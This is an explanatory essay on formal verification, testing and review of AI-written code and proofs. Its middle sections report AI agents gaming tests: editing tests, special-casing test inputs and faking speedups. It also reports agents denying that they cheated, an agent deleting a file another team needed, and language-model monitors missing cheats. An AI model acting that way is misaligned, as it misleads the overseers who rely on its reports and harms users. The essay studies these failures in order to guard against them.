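# Can the correctness of AI-written programs and proofs be guaranteed?

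## What it means for a program or a proof to be correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do, on every possible input. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the idea to papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Mathematicians now apply the same technique to their own theorems. In both fields, people write their proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks every step.

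For decades, proving programs correct was so laborious that hardly anyone outside research did it. The 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle to prove correct, or about half a person-day per line of C. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) used these figures to explain why industry had rarely adopted formal verification, and forecast that AI would make it mainstream. He gave three reasons: AI would soon make proofs vastly cheaper, people would want proofs so that they could skip reviewing AI-written code, and the precision of proofs would offset the unreliability of language models.

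The cost has since fallen much as Kleppmann expected. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that its AI, Claude, had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Nobody will read all of that, and some companies no longer plan to read ordinary code either. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* discusses a security firm whose AI agents write, test and ship its software with no human review. It is less clear whether most of the industry will turn to proofs instead, and Kleppmann suspected that the profession's culture would be the last obstacle.

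An artifact is the finished program, mathematical proof or trained neural network that an agent hands over. A specification is a precise statement of what the artifact must do. Correctness is always relative to a specification, and an artifact is correct if it meets it. This is narrower than everyday usage. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) points out that programmers tend to use "correct" to mean "has no bugs", and a bug can be anything that makes a user complain, including slowness and typos. The newsletter gives the example of a function named "inc" (for increment), whose only specification is that it takes an integer and returns an integer. The code subtracts one, but it is provably correct because the specification doesn't require the result to be larger than the input. This is a vacuous specification, meaning one so weak that wrong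 artifacts meet it as well as right ones.

The specification for a mathematical proof is the statement of the theorem. Mathematicians use "theorem" loosely for both the statement and its proof, but Lean keeps the two separate, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. A well-formed statement can be false.

### Preconditions, postconditions and termination

The usual way to specify a program comes from Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, who wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. His example divides x by y, both whole numbers from zero up, by repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that

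x = r + y × q, and r < y.

The proof is short. The equation holds at the start because x = x + y × 0. Each pass through the loop subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which adds y back, so the right-hand side stays the same. The loop stops only when r is less than y. This shows, without running the program, that both halves of the postcondition are true for every x and y whenever the program finishes.

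If y is 0, the program subtracts nothing from r on each pass, so r stays at least 0 and the loop runs forever. Hoare's theorem still holds, even though it has no precondition, because his notation includes the condition "provided that the program successfully terminates". Computer scientists call this partial correctness, meaning that the postcondition holds if the program finishes. Total correctness also requires that the program does finish. For the division program, this needs the precondition that y is greater than 0. Then r shrinks by at least one on each pass and can't go below zero, so the loop has to end.

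The difference between partial and total correctness matters because a program that loops forever on every input is partially correct with respect to every specification.

### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the only postcondition they write is that the output is in order. A program that always returns the empty list meets it. This wouldn't work for an array, whose length is fixed, but *Another classic mis-specification*, from the University of Washington, describes a program that meets the postcondition by overwriting the array with the numbers from 1 to n, regardless of what the array contained.

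So the specification must tie the output to the input. A first attempt might demand that the two lists have the same members. That is still too weak when the input contains duplicates, as F*'s *Case Study* notes, since a program could turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3 and pass. What the specification needs is that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with the same number of copies of each item. Rearrangement isn't enough by itself either (a program could hand back its input untouched), but together the two conditions work:

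for every list L, sort(L) is in order, and sort(L) is a rearrangement of L.

For plain numbers, only one list satisfies both conditions. But when people are sorted by surname, two Smiths can appear in either order, and anyone who needs them to keep their original order has to add that as a third condition.

The course notes *Week 9* work through the example in Lean. The sorting program takes about six lines and its proof about sixty, while the specification takes four. Much of the appeal of formal verification is that a person who relies on the checker can read only those four lines. Specifications are not always this short. As a shortcut, Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, suggests in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) writing a slow program that is obviously right and using it as the specification for a fast one.

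Neither condition covers speed, memory use or secrecy, so a correct program can still fail its users on any of them. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service" and security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A correct sorting program on a computer that loses power every hour gives an unreliable service. De Moura's example for security is an encryption library that passes every test but whose running time varies slightly with the secret key, so that an attacker who measures it can learn the key. The library may still be correct, though insecure, unless its specification requires a running time that doesn't depend on the key.

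A program's correctness does not determine whether it is useful. A program that takes a year to sort a million entries may be correct, but few people would want it. One that fails only on lists longer than any its owner will ever keep is incorrect but still meets the owner's needs.

### Certificates and checkers

A certificate is evidence that comes with a result and lets someone else check it. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, works with solvers, which are programs that look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. If a solver finds such values, they serve as the certificate, because anyone can put them into the formula and check that it is true. If the solver answers that no such values exist, there are none to check. That answer is often the one that matters in security work, because it can mean that no attack path exists.

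The remedy is for the solver to supply a proof along with its "no". For example, no values of x and y satisfy all four of the conditions "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". The proof has two steps. If x were false, the first condition would make y true, and the second would then fail, so x must be true. But if x is true, the third condition makes y true, and the fourth fails. A program that checks this proof only follows the steps it receives and doesn't search for anything, so it can be far smaller than the solver.

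A certificate of that kind shows only that a single answer is correct, whereas a proof that a program meets its specification covers every future run and needs to be checked only once.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it can accept every true claim of the relevant kind. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. People who build checkers for untrusted work care much more about soundness. Philipp accepts that his checkers may reject some good certificates, which reduces coverage but never soundness. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the claim is false.

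### Trusting an author and trusting a check

Most people who install a program or cite a theorem trust whoever produced it, or others who have looked it over. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how an operating system can do without this trust when it runs someone else's code inside its own core, as it often has reason to do, even though a mistake there could corrupt everything. The operating system publishes a safety policy, the outsider sends the code with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the operating system checks the proof before running the code. For their test programs, which filtered network traffic, the check took between 1 and 3 milliseconds. The operating system doesn't need to trust the sender, and code altered on the way passes the check only if it still obeys the policy. The policy covered safe use of memory and little else,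 so a filter could pass the check and still let the wrong traffic through.

Proof assistants extend the idea to any claim that people can state in the assistant's language. Lean is a large piece of software, but only its kernel, the small component that checks every proof step, has to be right. De Moura says such a kernel is a few thousand lines long, with the AI and all other automation "outside the trust boundary". He told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that users can also export a Lean proof and run it through separate checkers, two of which have been formally verified.

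In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims that come with a Lean certificate, but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction, in which a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who gives way only when compelled. Lean automates the skeptic's role. Friedman objects that a reader who merely sees the certificate has not been compelled by anything, and doesn't *know* the theorem until he has studied it.

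He seems right that trust remains. A reader who believes the words "checked in Lean" relies on the people who built Lean and on whoever ran it. But this differs from trusting an author, because the reader can repeat the check on another machine or with another checker. The same few thousand lines of code also check every proof by every author, so scrutinizing that code benefits all of them. A certificate cannot give the understanding that comes from working through an argument, which for many mathematicians is a large part of the reason to have a proof.

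### An argument that does not mention the author

The case for trusting an artifact without trusting whoever made it has four premises:

1. A checker accepted a proof that the artifact meets its specification.
2. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
3. The specification expresses what people wanted.
4. What runs behaves as the proof assumes.

Therefore the artifact does what people wanted.

If premises 1 and 2 hold, the proof is valid. But a proof concerns a mathematical description of the program and the computer it will run on, so premise 4 is needed to apply the result to the actual program and computer. Premise 3 is needed to connect the specification to what somebody had in mind. Hoare recognized most of this in 1969, when he made the value of a proof conditional on users being able to describe their intentions rigorously and on the programming language and hardware behaving as his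 axioms required.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, reach nearly the same division by asking how accepted software goes wrong. They distinguish an evaluation gap, where a faulty program gets past the evaluator (premises 1 and 2), a requirement gap between the written requirements and the intention behind them (premise 3), and a model gap between the assumed environment and the real one (premise 4). One of their cases involves a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. An AI agent asked to speed one up made it six times as fast, and the new version passed every correctness test. But it had stopped storing the values and instead regenerated them when asked, which worked because the benchmark's values were predictable. A proof would not have caught this, since nobody had written down that the store must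 keep whatever its clients give it, and the benchmark looked nothing like real use.

Krentsel and colleagues hold that a sound proof can close the evaluation gap, while nobody can generally certify the other two closed in an open and changing world. That sounds right for a database or a self-driving car. It is too gloomy for pure mathematics, where premise 4 has almost nothing to do, because a theorem about whole numbers doesn't run on anything. (The checker does, but that falls under premise 2.)

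The argument is valid, so any doubt about the conclusion must come from doubt about a premise. At worst these doubts add up, so someone who gives each premise a probability of 99% should give the conclusion at least 96%, regardless of how the premises depend on one another. If a premise is false, the artifact may still be correct, but this argument no longer supports that conclusion.

The argument could work for an AI agent that nobody trusts because no premise mentions the author. If the four premises are true, it does not matter whether the agent is careless or dishonest, or found the proof by luck. But the agent can affect whether they are true. According to Philipp, an agent rewarded for passing the check might weaken the specification until it is trivial, slip an unproved assumption into the proof, or exploit a bug in the checker. His system therefore freezes each specification after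 a human has reviewed it and blocks the agents that write the code from changing it. He concedes that people can still freeze a wrong specification.

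## What testing and review can establish

Most software in use today has not been proved correct. People rely on it because it has passed tests and, in many cases, because someone other than its author has read the code. AI agents can write and run tests far faster than people can, but even a large number of tests may not make a proof unnecessary.

A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right answer. A pass shows that the program was right for that input, on that machine, at that time. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Tests can therefore support only probabilistic conclusions about the untried inputs.

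### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n of those inputs at random. The program passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so 100 passes are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Its chance of passing 300 tests is only about 5%.

To find the failure rate that n passes exclude with 95% confidence, set the probability to 5%:

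(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who runs 3,000 random tests and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the program fails on at most 0.1% of inputs. This means a program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The probability that this particular program's failure rate is below 0.1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such programs usually are.

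The rule of three assumes that the tester draws inputs independently and at random from the conditions in which people will use the program. Few test suites do this, because programmers mostly pick tests by hand, aiming at cases they expect to go wrong. That is a good way to find bugs, but it gives no basis for estimating a failure rate. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, points out that if the developer and the language model both overlook an edge case, the tests will pass and the program will stay broken. The essay recommends property-based testing, in which a tool generates thousands of random inputs and checks that some general property holds for each. This is closer to what the rule requires, though the generated inputs may look nothing like those of real users. The property also has to be strong enough to catch errors. The essay's example for a sorting program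 checks only that the output is in order, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

The tester also needs a way to recognize every wrong answer, and the program must not change during testing. Fixing a bug creates a new program, so strictly speaking the test count starts again from zero.

A low failure rate gives little protection against someone who chooses inputs to cause harm. Random testing will almost certainly miss a fault that one input in 10^18 triggers, but an attacker who reads the code may find it in an afternoon. Whoever trains a neural network can also hide such a fault in it.

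### Life-critical software

Engineers who build flight controls and similar systems have traditionally aimed for a probability of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion, for a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can confirm the stricter figures by testing. A system that fails once in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before its first failure. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take three times as long without any failure.

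Testing many copies at once takes less time. For a target ten times as strict, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, Butler and Finelli calculated that testing would take 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They were considering fault-tolerant computers so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten. Software alone is now much cheaper to copy, and a million copies in a data center could run for three billion hours in about four months. But those copies would run in a simulation, and the result would hold only if the simulation produced unusual combinations of weather and sensor faults as often as the real world does, which is very hard to establish for events this rare.

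Butler and Finelli also considered whether programmers could shorten testing by extrapolating from how fast the failure rate falls as they remove bugs. In one of their examples, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

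Tests can still support more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), of the British defense laboratory Dstl, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. To show that a program fails less than once in 10,000 hours, for example, testers need 30,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred machines can complete in under two weeks. That level of reliability would be plenty for most commercial software.

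### How the search for a passing program weakens the tests

A user who receives a finished program usually wants to know how likely it is to be right. This depends on what the author was producing before anyone ran the tests. Suppose that 20% of the programs an agent writes for some kind of task are right, that right programs always pass, and that wrong ones pass 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 programs, 200 are right and pass. Of the 800 wrong ones, 40 pass. The probability that a passing program is right is therefore

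0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.2 / 0.24 ≈ 83%.

So even tests that catch 95% of wrong programs leave one passing program in six wrong.

If the agent keeps writing programs in the same way and hands over the first that passes the tests, the figure for this kind of task stays at 83%. Retrying becomes a problem when a task is so hard that every program the agent writes for it is wrong. If the agent makes only one attempt, the program fails the tests 95% of the time, and the user learns that the agent couldn't do the task. With 50 attempts, the chance that at least one wrong program passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, so the user will probably receive a wrong program.

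An agent that learns from its failed attempts can make tests less reliable, because it may learn to pass them without solving the task. Suppose 20% of its programs are correct and all of those pass. If half of the wrong programs also pass, only a third of the passing programs are correct. If all of the wrong programs pass, that share falls to 20%, the same as before testing.

The rule of three requires the tester to draw the tests without regard to the program, so it also fails when an author sees the tests and fits the program to them. A program that looks up 3,000 expected answers in a table will pass those 3,000 tests and may get everything else wrong.

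Hiding the tests mostly prevents an author from fitting programs to them, and it requires surprisingly few extra tests. If an author submits N programs and learns only whether each one passed all n hidden tests, the chance that any program with a failure rate above p gets through is at most N × (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 0.1%, keeping that chance to 5% takes about 17,000 tests for a million programs, compared with about 3,000 for one. However, this bound applies only if the author doesn't learn which tests failed or why, and a programmer needs that information to fix an honest mistake.

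### Agents that exploit tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often agents cheat on coding tasks. They took existing tasks, each with an English description and a set of tests, and changed the tests to contradict the description. In the "one-off" version they changed one expected answer, and in the "conflicting" version they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the description if the tests disagreed with it and not to modify the tests, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

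OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks built from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks built from LiveCodeBench, which consists of smaller algorithmic problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test's input, or that counted how often the test had called it so that it could return two different answers to the same input. Another trick was to return an object that counts as equal to anything.

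Small changes to the instructions or setup could greatly affect how often the models cheated. When loosely instructed to pass all the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. When instructed to stop and explain if a test looked wrong, it cheated on 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, an option to hand the problem to a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks.

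Impossible tasks exaggerate the problem, since an agent that can pass honestly has less reason to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) provides real data to compare with the selection calculation, from 22 models tested on a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, and 37.1% of all passes involved cheating.

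Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan ran each variant only five times, so the margins are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The firm also counts behavior other than gaming tests, as in one scenario where an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Astra's rate shows that frequent cheating isn't inevitable, but at that rate an agent doing a thousand such tasks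 a day would still cheat on about eight of them.

Cheating is a particular risk when the task is to make a program faster. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that on GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software, up to 30% of a model's attempts were cheats that the correctness tests missed. Another example is the agent that made a key-value store six times faster by no longer storing data. A single test that saved a freshly generated random value and then read it back could have caught this. But someone would have had to think of that test, and anyone who did could also have written the missing requirement.

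A program proved correct still needs realistic speed tests. *The engine knew the row numbers* (Foma, 2026) describes a database engine that AI agents built and formally verified, with reported speedups of 22 to 61 times on some queries. The engine gave right answers on every database, but part of its speed came from a shortcut that helps only when rows are numbered as they are in a standard benchmark.

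### Review by people and by other models

Someone who reads the code can catch much of this. A reader would easily notice a line that checks whether the input is 7 and, if so, returns whatever the test expects. But such a line is hard to find when there is a lot of code to read. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and a person who read one line every two seconds for eight hours a day would need about two and a half years to finish it.

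Other models can review large amounts of AI-written code, but they miss some of the cheating. When Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Asking the model that wrote the code is no substitute for this review. The Next Web reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks, all of them cheated and most would not admit it afterward.

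Reviewers are also useful for questions that no program can settle, such as whether a set of tests is enough to show that a requirement holds. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), nikomatsakis suggests having the agent record its evidence and reasoning. An ordinary program then checks that the evidence exists and is up to date, and other agents later recheck the reasoning. nikomatsakis considers this stronger than tests alone, but accepts that no program can check reasoning written in English.

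Using several reviewers can make up for the weakness of each, but how much it helps depends almost entirely on whether their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers each miss 40% of cheats, only 16% get past both when their misses are independent, but 40% do when they miss the same ones.

Mistakes in separately written versions of a program have turned out not to be independent. A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, tested the idea of having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. The experimenters ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and on average a version failed on 0.07% of them. If two such versions failed independently, they would fail together on about one input in two million. The versions failed together much more often than that model predicts, and the experimenters rejected independence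 at the 99% confidence level. People who reason about the same problem can make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli explain that the usual argument for treating separate pieces of hardware as independent does not carry over to programs, because programming errors come from human reasoning.

Experiments also cannot show that reliable programs fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. That is a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent, yet 100 years of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

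Language models have more in common than Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Several reviewers may be copies of one model, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are probably not independent. The same agent may also write both the code and its tests. In *Floe Hits Alpha*, a developer who had agents build a whole data platform complains that they produced tests that passed because one agent had written both.

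Agents that work together also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These agents were writing solutions, not reviewing them, but reviewers that read the same shared record could be influenced in the same way. This is a reason to withhold the author's messages and other reviewers' verdicts from each reviewer until it has reached its own verdict.

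### What testing has in its favor

Testing doesn't require a full specification. In fuzzing, a tester runs a program on random input and watches for crashes, without needing to specify what the program is for. People can also often recognize a wrong answer, such as a driving route that goes through a lake, even when they couldn't have stated the rule it breaks or defined a good answer.

A failed test also shows conclusively that a program is incorrect, and anyone can confirm the wrong answer by running the program again on the same input. A failed attempt to prove a program correct is inconclusive, because the program may be wrong or the proof may just be hard to find.

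Some experienced programmers trust testing more than review. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes working with AI agents using heavy testing and no code review, and reports much higher quality than any review-based process its author has seen. A skeptic who followed this advice and tried fuzzing with Claude soon found several kinds of bug worth fixing. The claim of higher quality rests on one programmer's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the fact that a test takes almost no effort to repeat, while a second reading by the same model may repeat the first one's mistakes.

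Finally, a test runs the program on a real machine, with its compiler, operating system and libraries, while a proof only makes assumptions about these. Testing can therefore catch faults in premise 4, that what runs behaves as the proof assumes. It can also show people that they specified the wrong thing, because they see what the program does. Fuzzing has found faults around a compression program that had a machine-checked proof, in parts that the proof did not cover.

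## Why no general correctness checker can exist, and how a supplied proof helps

A program can pass any number of tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried. No tool can determine, for every program and specification, whether the program is correct on every input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer even the much simpler question of whether any given program ever finishes. But someone who receives a program from an untrusted author can ask for a proof that it is correct, which is easy to check.

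### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. Turing proved that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program and every input. The answer is still often obvious for a particular program. For example, a program with no loops and no functions that call themselves always stops.

The textbook chapter *Universality and uncomputability* reprints a short proof that the computer scientist Christopher Strachey published in 1965 as a letter to a journal. (Turing had explained a proof to him in a railway carriage in 1953, and Strachey had forgotten the details.) Suppose somebody has written a halting checker T, which takes the text of a program and an input, always answers, and is always right. Anyone could then use T to write another program, which we can call Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program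 and does two things:

1. It runs T to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text.
2. If T answers yes, Contrary loops forever. If T answers no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if T predicts that it will stop, and it stops if T predicts that it will loop forever. T is wrong either way, so T cannot exist.

For any proposed checker that always answers, this argument produces a specific program that the checker gets wrong. The chapter's example is a crude checker that answers "never stops" whenever a program contains a loop. Contrary contains a loop, so the checker answers "never stops", and Contrary then stops at once. A better checker would get this Contrary right but fail on the version of Contrary built from that better checker.

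Less contrived programs can also be hard to judge. A few lines of Python can go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. That program stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A halting checker would therefore settle the conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

Because real computers have finite memory, a checker could in principle, but not in practice, determine whether a program that receives no new input will ever stop. It would run the program until the program either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, and no checker could wait for a program to go through that many.

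The theorem also applies to more intelligent checkers. An AI model is itself a program, so every model will give a wrong answer or no answer for some programs. According to the chapter, the best current answer is that people and quantum computers cannot solve the halting problem either. A very capable model could still be right about nearly every program that people actually write.

### Rice's theorem

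In his doctoral dissertation of 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem concerns properties of behavior, which depend only on the output a program gives for each input (and on whether it gives one at all), and not on how somebody wrote it. The chapter's example is a pair of programs that double a whole number, one by multiplying it by 2 and the other by adding 2 over and over in a loop. For numbers from zero up they have all the same properties of behavior, although only one of them contains a loop. A property is trivial if every program has it or no program does. Rice's theorem is then:

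For any non-trivial property of behavior, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof is a reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another. Take the property of being a correct sorting program, and suppose that somebody has a checker D that always decides it correctly. Here is how to use D to find out whether some program N stops on some input x. Write a new program M that takes a list and does the following:

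1. It runs N on x and ignores the output.
2. It sorts the list with a standard sorting program and returns the result.

If N stops on x, M reaches the second step whatever list it receives, so it is a correct sorting program, though perhaps a slow one. If N never stops on x, M never gets past the first step and returns nothing for any list. So M is a correct sorting program exactly when N stops on x, and we could use D's answer about M to determine whether N stops on x. We would only have to write M and give its text to D, without running M, which might take forever. Since no procedure can solve the halting problem, D cannot exist.

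The same argument works for another property if the second step is replaced with any program that has the property, and if a program that never stops lacks it, as with sorting. A program that never stops does have some properties, such as "never outputs a negative number". For those, the argument rules out a checker for the opposite property. It therefore rules out a checker for the original property too, because swapping that checker's answers would give a checker for the opposite.

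The theorem also limits de Moura's suggestion of using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. No procedure can always determine whether two programs give the same output on every input. If one could, it could check whether any program sorts numbers correctly by comparing it with a slow sorting program, which the theorem rules out.

The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a variable named k, which a computer can answer by reading the program. Some other questions outside the theorem are still impossible for a computer to answer in general. The chapter's example is whether a program stops on the input 0 and contains no variable named Yale. The answer depends partly on the text, since renaming a variable can change it. But a procedure that could always answer this question would also solve the halting problem, because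 anyone could first rename any variable called Yale, and the answer would then depend only on whether the program stops on 0.

### What Rice's theorem permits

The theorem rules out only a procedure that always answers, is always right, works on every program, and decides a non-trivial property of behavior. A procedure that lacks even one of these features can still exist.

A test suite always gives an answer, but the answer is sometimes wrong. Other tools avoid wrong answers by sometimes answering "unknown". Such a tool might accept a program when it finds a proof of correctness, reject it when it finds an input that produces a wrong output, and answer "unknown" otherwise. Rice's theorem implies that every such tool will answer "unknown" for some programs, but not how common those are among the programs people want to check. That depends on the tool and the programs, and a tool can always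 be improved to handle more of them.

Language designers can also restrict which programs people can write. Operating systems have long let applications supply small filters that select the network traffic they want. In the BSD Packet Filter, a widely used design from the early 1990s, the filter language had no loops, so every filter was certain to stop. But a language without loops can't express some useful programs. Another option is to restrict the question. For example, a person can easily find out whether a program stops on a given input within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

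The remaining option is to require a proof from whoever writes the program. *Universality and uncomputability* points out that although nobody can certify an arbitrary program, people can write a program in a way that makes it easier to certify. Programmers usually have some reason to think their program will work, and a proof is that reason written out in full. The recipient then only has to check whether the proof is valid, and Rice's theorem does not apply to that question.

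### How a checker reads a proof

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules of inference for deriving new statements from earlier ones. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure can recognize both the axioms and the correct uses of the rules. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a rule.

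One common rule lets anyone who has proved A and "if A then B" conclude B. To check a line that cites this rule, the checker looks up the two earlier lines and compares the symbols. The check is the same whether A is about prime numbers or network traffic. The checker also confirms that the last line is the statement the author was supposed to prove. The list is finite and each line takes a finite amount of work, so the checker always finishes. It never has to search for the next step, because the author has written it down.

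### True statements without proofs

Some correct programs will never pass such a checker, because the system contains no proof that they are correct. This follows from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. With an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936, the theorem is that in any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, there are statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove. (A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.)

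If a formal system proves only true statements about whether programs stop, then some program never stops even though the system has no proof that it never stops. Suppose instead that the system had such a proof for every program that never stops. One could then find out whether any program stops by running it while checking all possible texts, in order of length, for a proof that it never stops. Either the program would stop or a proof would turn up, so this method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

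A second program could run this one and delete all the user's files if it ever stops. The second program is harmless because the first never stops, but nobody can prove in that system that it is harmless.

The encyclopedia entry warns against concluding that some truths cannot be proved at all. Gödel's theorem is about what a particular system can prove, and anyone can build a stronger system by adding the missing statement as an axiom. The new system will then have gaps of its own. (Gödel's second theorem, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, has more bearing on trust in the checker than on the programs it checks.)

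For everyday software, incompleteness is probably a minor worry. The entry describes ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as "more than sufficient for the derivation of all ordinary mathematics", and the correctness of a web server is unlikely to depend on anything beyond them. When an author can't produce a proof for a correct program, one probably exists but takes too much work to find.

Some weaker systems are complete, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. A procedure can decide whether each statement in it is true or false. This is useful for checking programs, because much of what programs do with numbers is adding, subtracting and comparing them.

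### Proving a loop correct

Loops are the main difficulty in proving a program correct, since a loop can run any number of times and nobody can go through the cases one by one. This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
```

The precondition is that n is a whole number and at least 0. The postcondition is that s = n(n + 1)/2, the formula for the sum.

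To prove it, the author supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program is about to test whether to go around again. The equation x = r + y × q did this job in Hoare's division program. Here the invariant is

s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n.

The author has to prove that the loop invariant is true when the loop starts, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends.

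At the start, i and s are both 0. The equation becomes 0 = 0 × 1/2, which is true, and 0 ≤ n follows from the precondition.

For preservation, suppose that the invariant is true and that i < n, so the loop runs once more. The new value of i is i + 1, and the program adds this to s. The new value of s is therefore

i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2,

which is the formula for s with i + 1 in place of i. Also, i and n are whole numbers, so if i was less than n then i + 1 is at most n. Both halves of the invariant are true again.

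The loop ends when i < n is false, which means i ≥ n. The invariant gives i ≤ n, so i = n. Substituting n for i in the equation gives s = n(n + 1)/2, which is the postcondition.

These three conditions cover every n and every number of passes, much as a proof by induction does. Verus' *Loops and invariants*, part of the guide to a tool that verifies programs written in Rust, uses almost the same example and notes that for n = 10 the invariant must be true 11 times, once before each pass and once after the last. The invariant therefore contains i ≤ n rather than i < n, which is false after the last pass. An invariant can also be too weak. Without i ≤ n, the proof would establish only that i is at least n when the loop ends, and the last step would fail.

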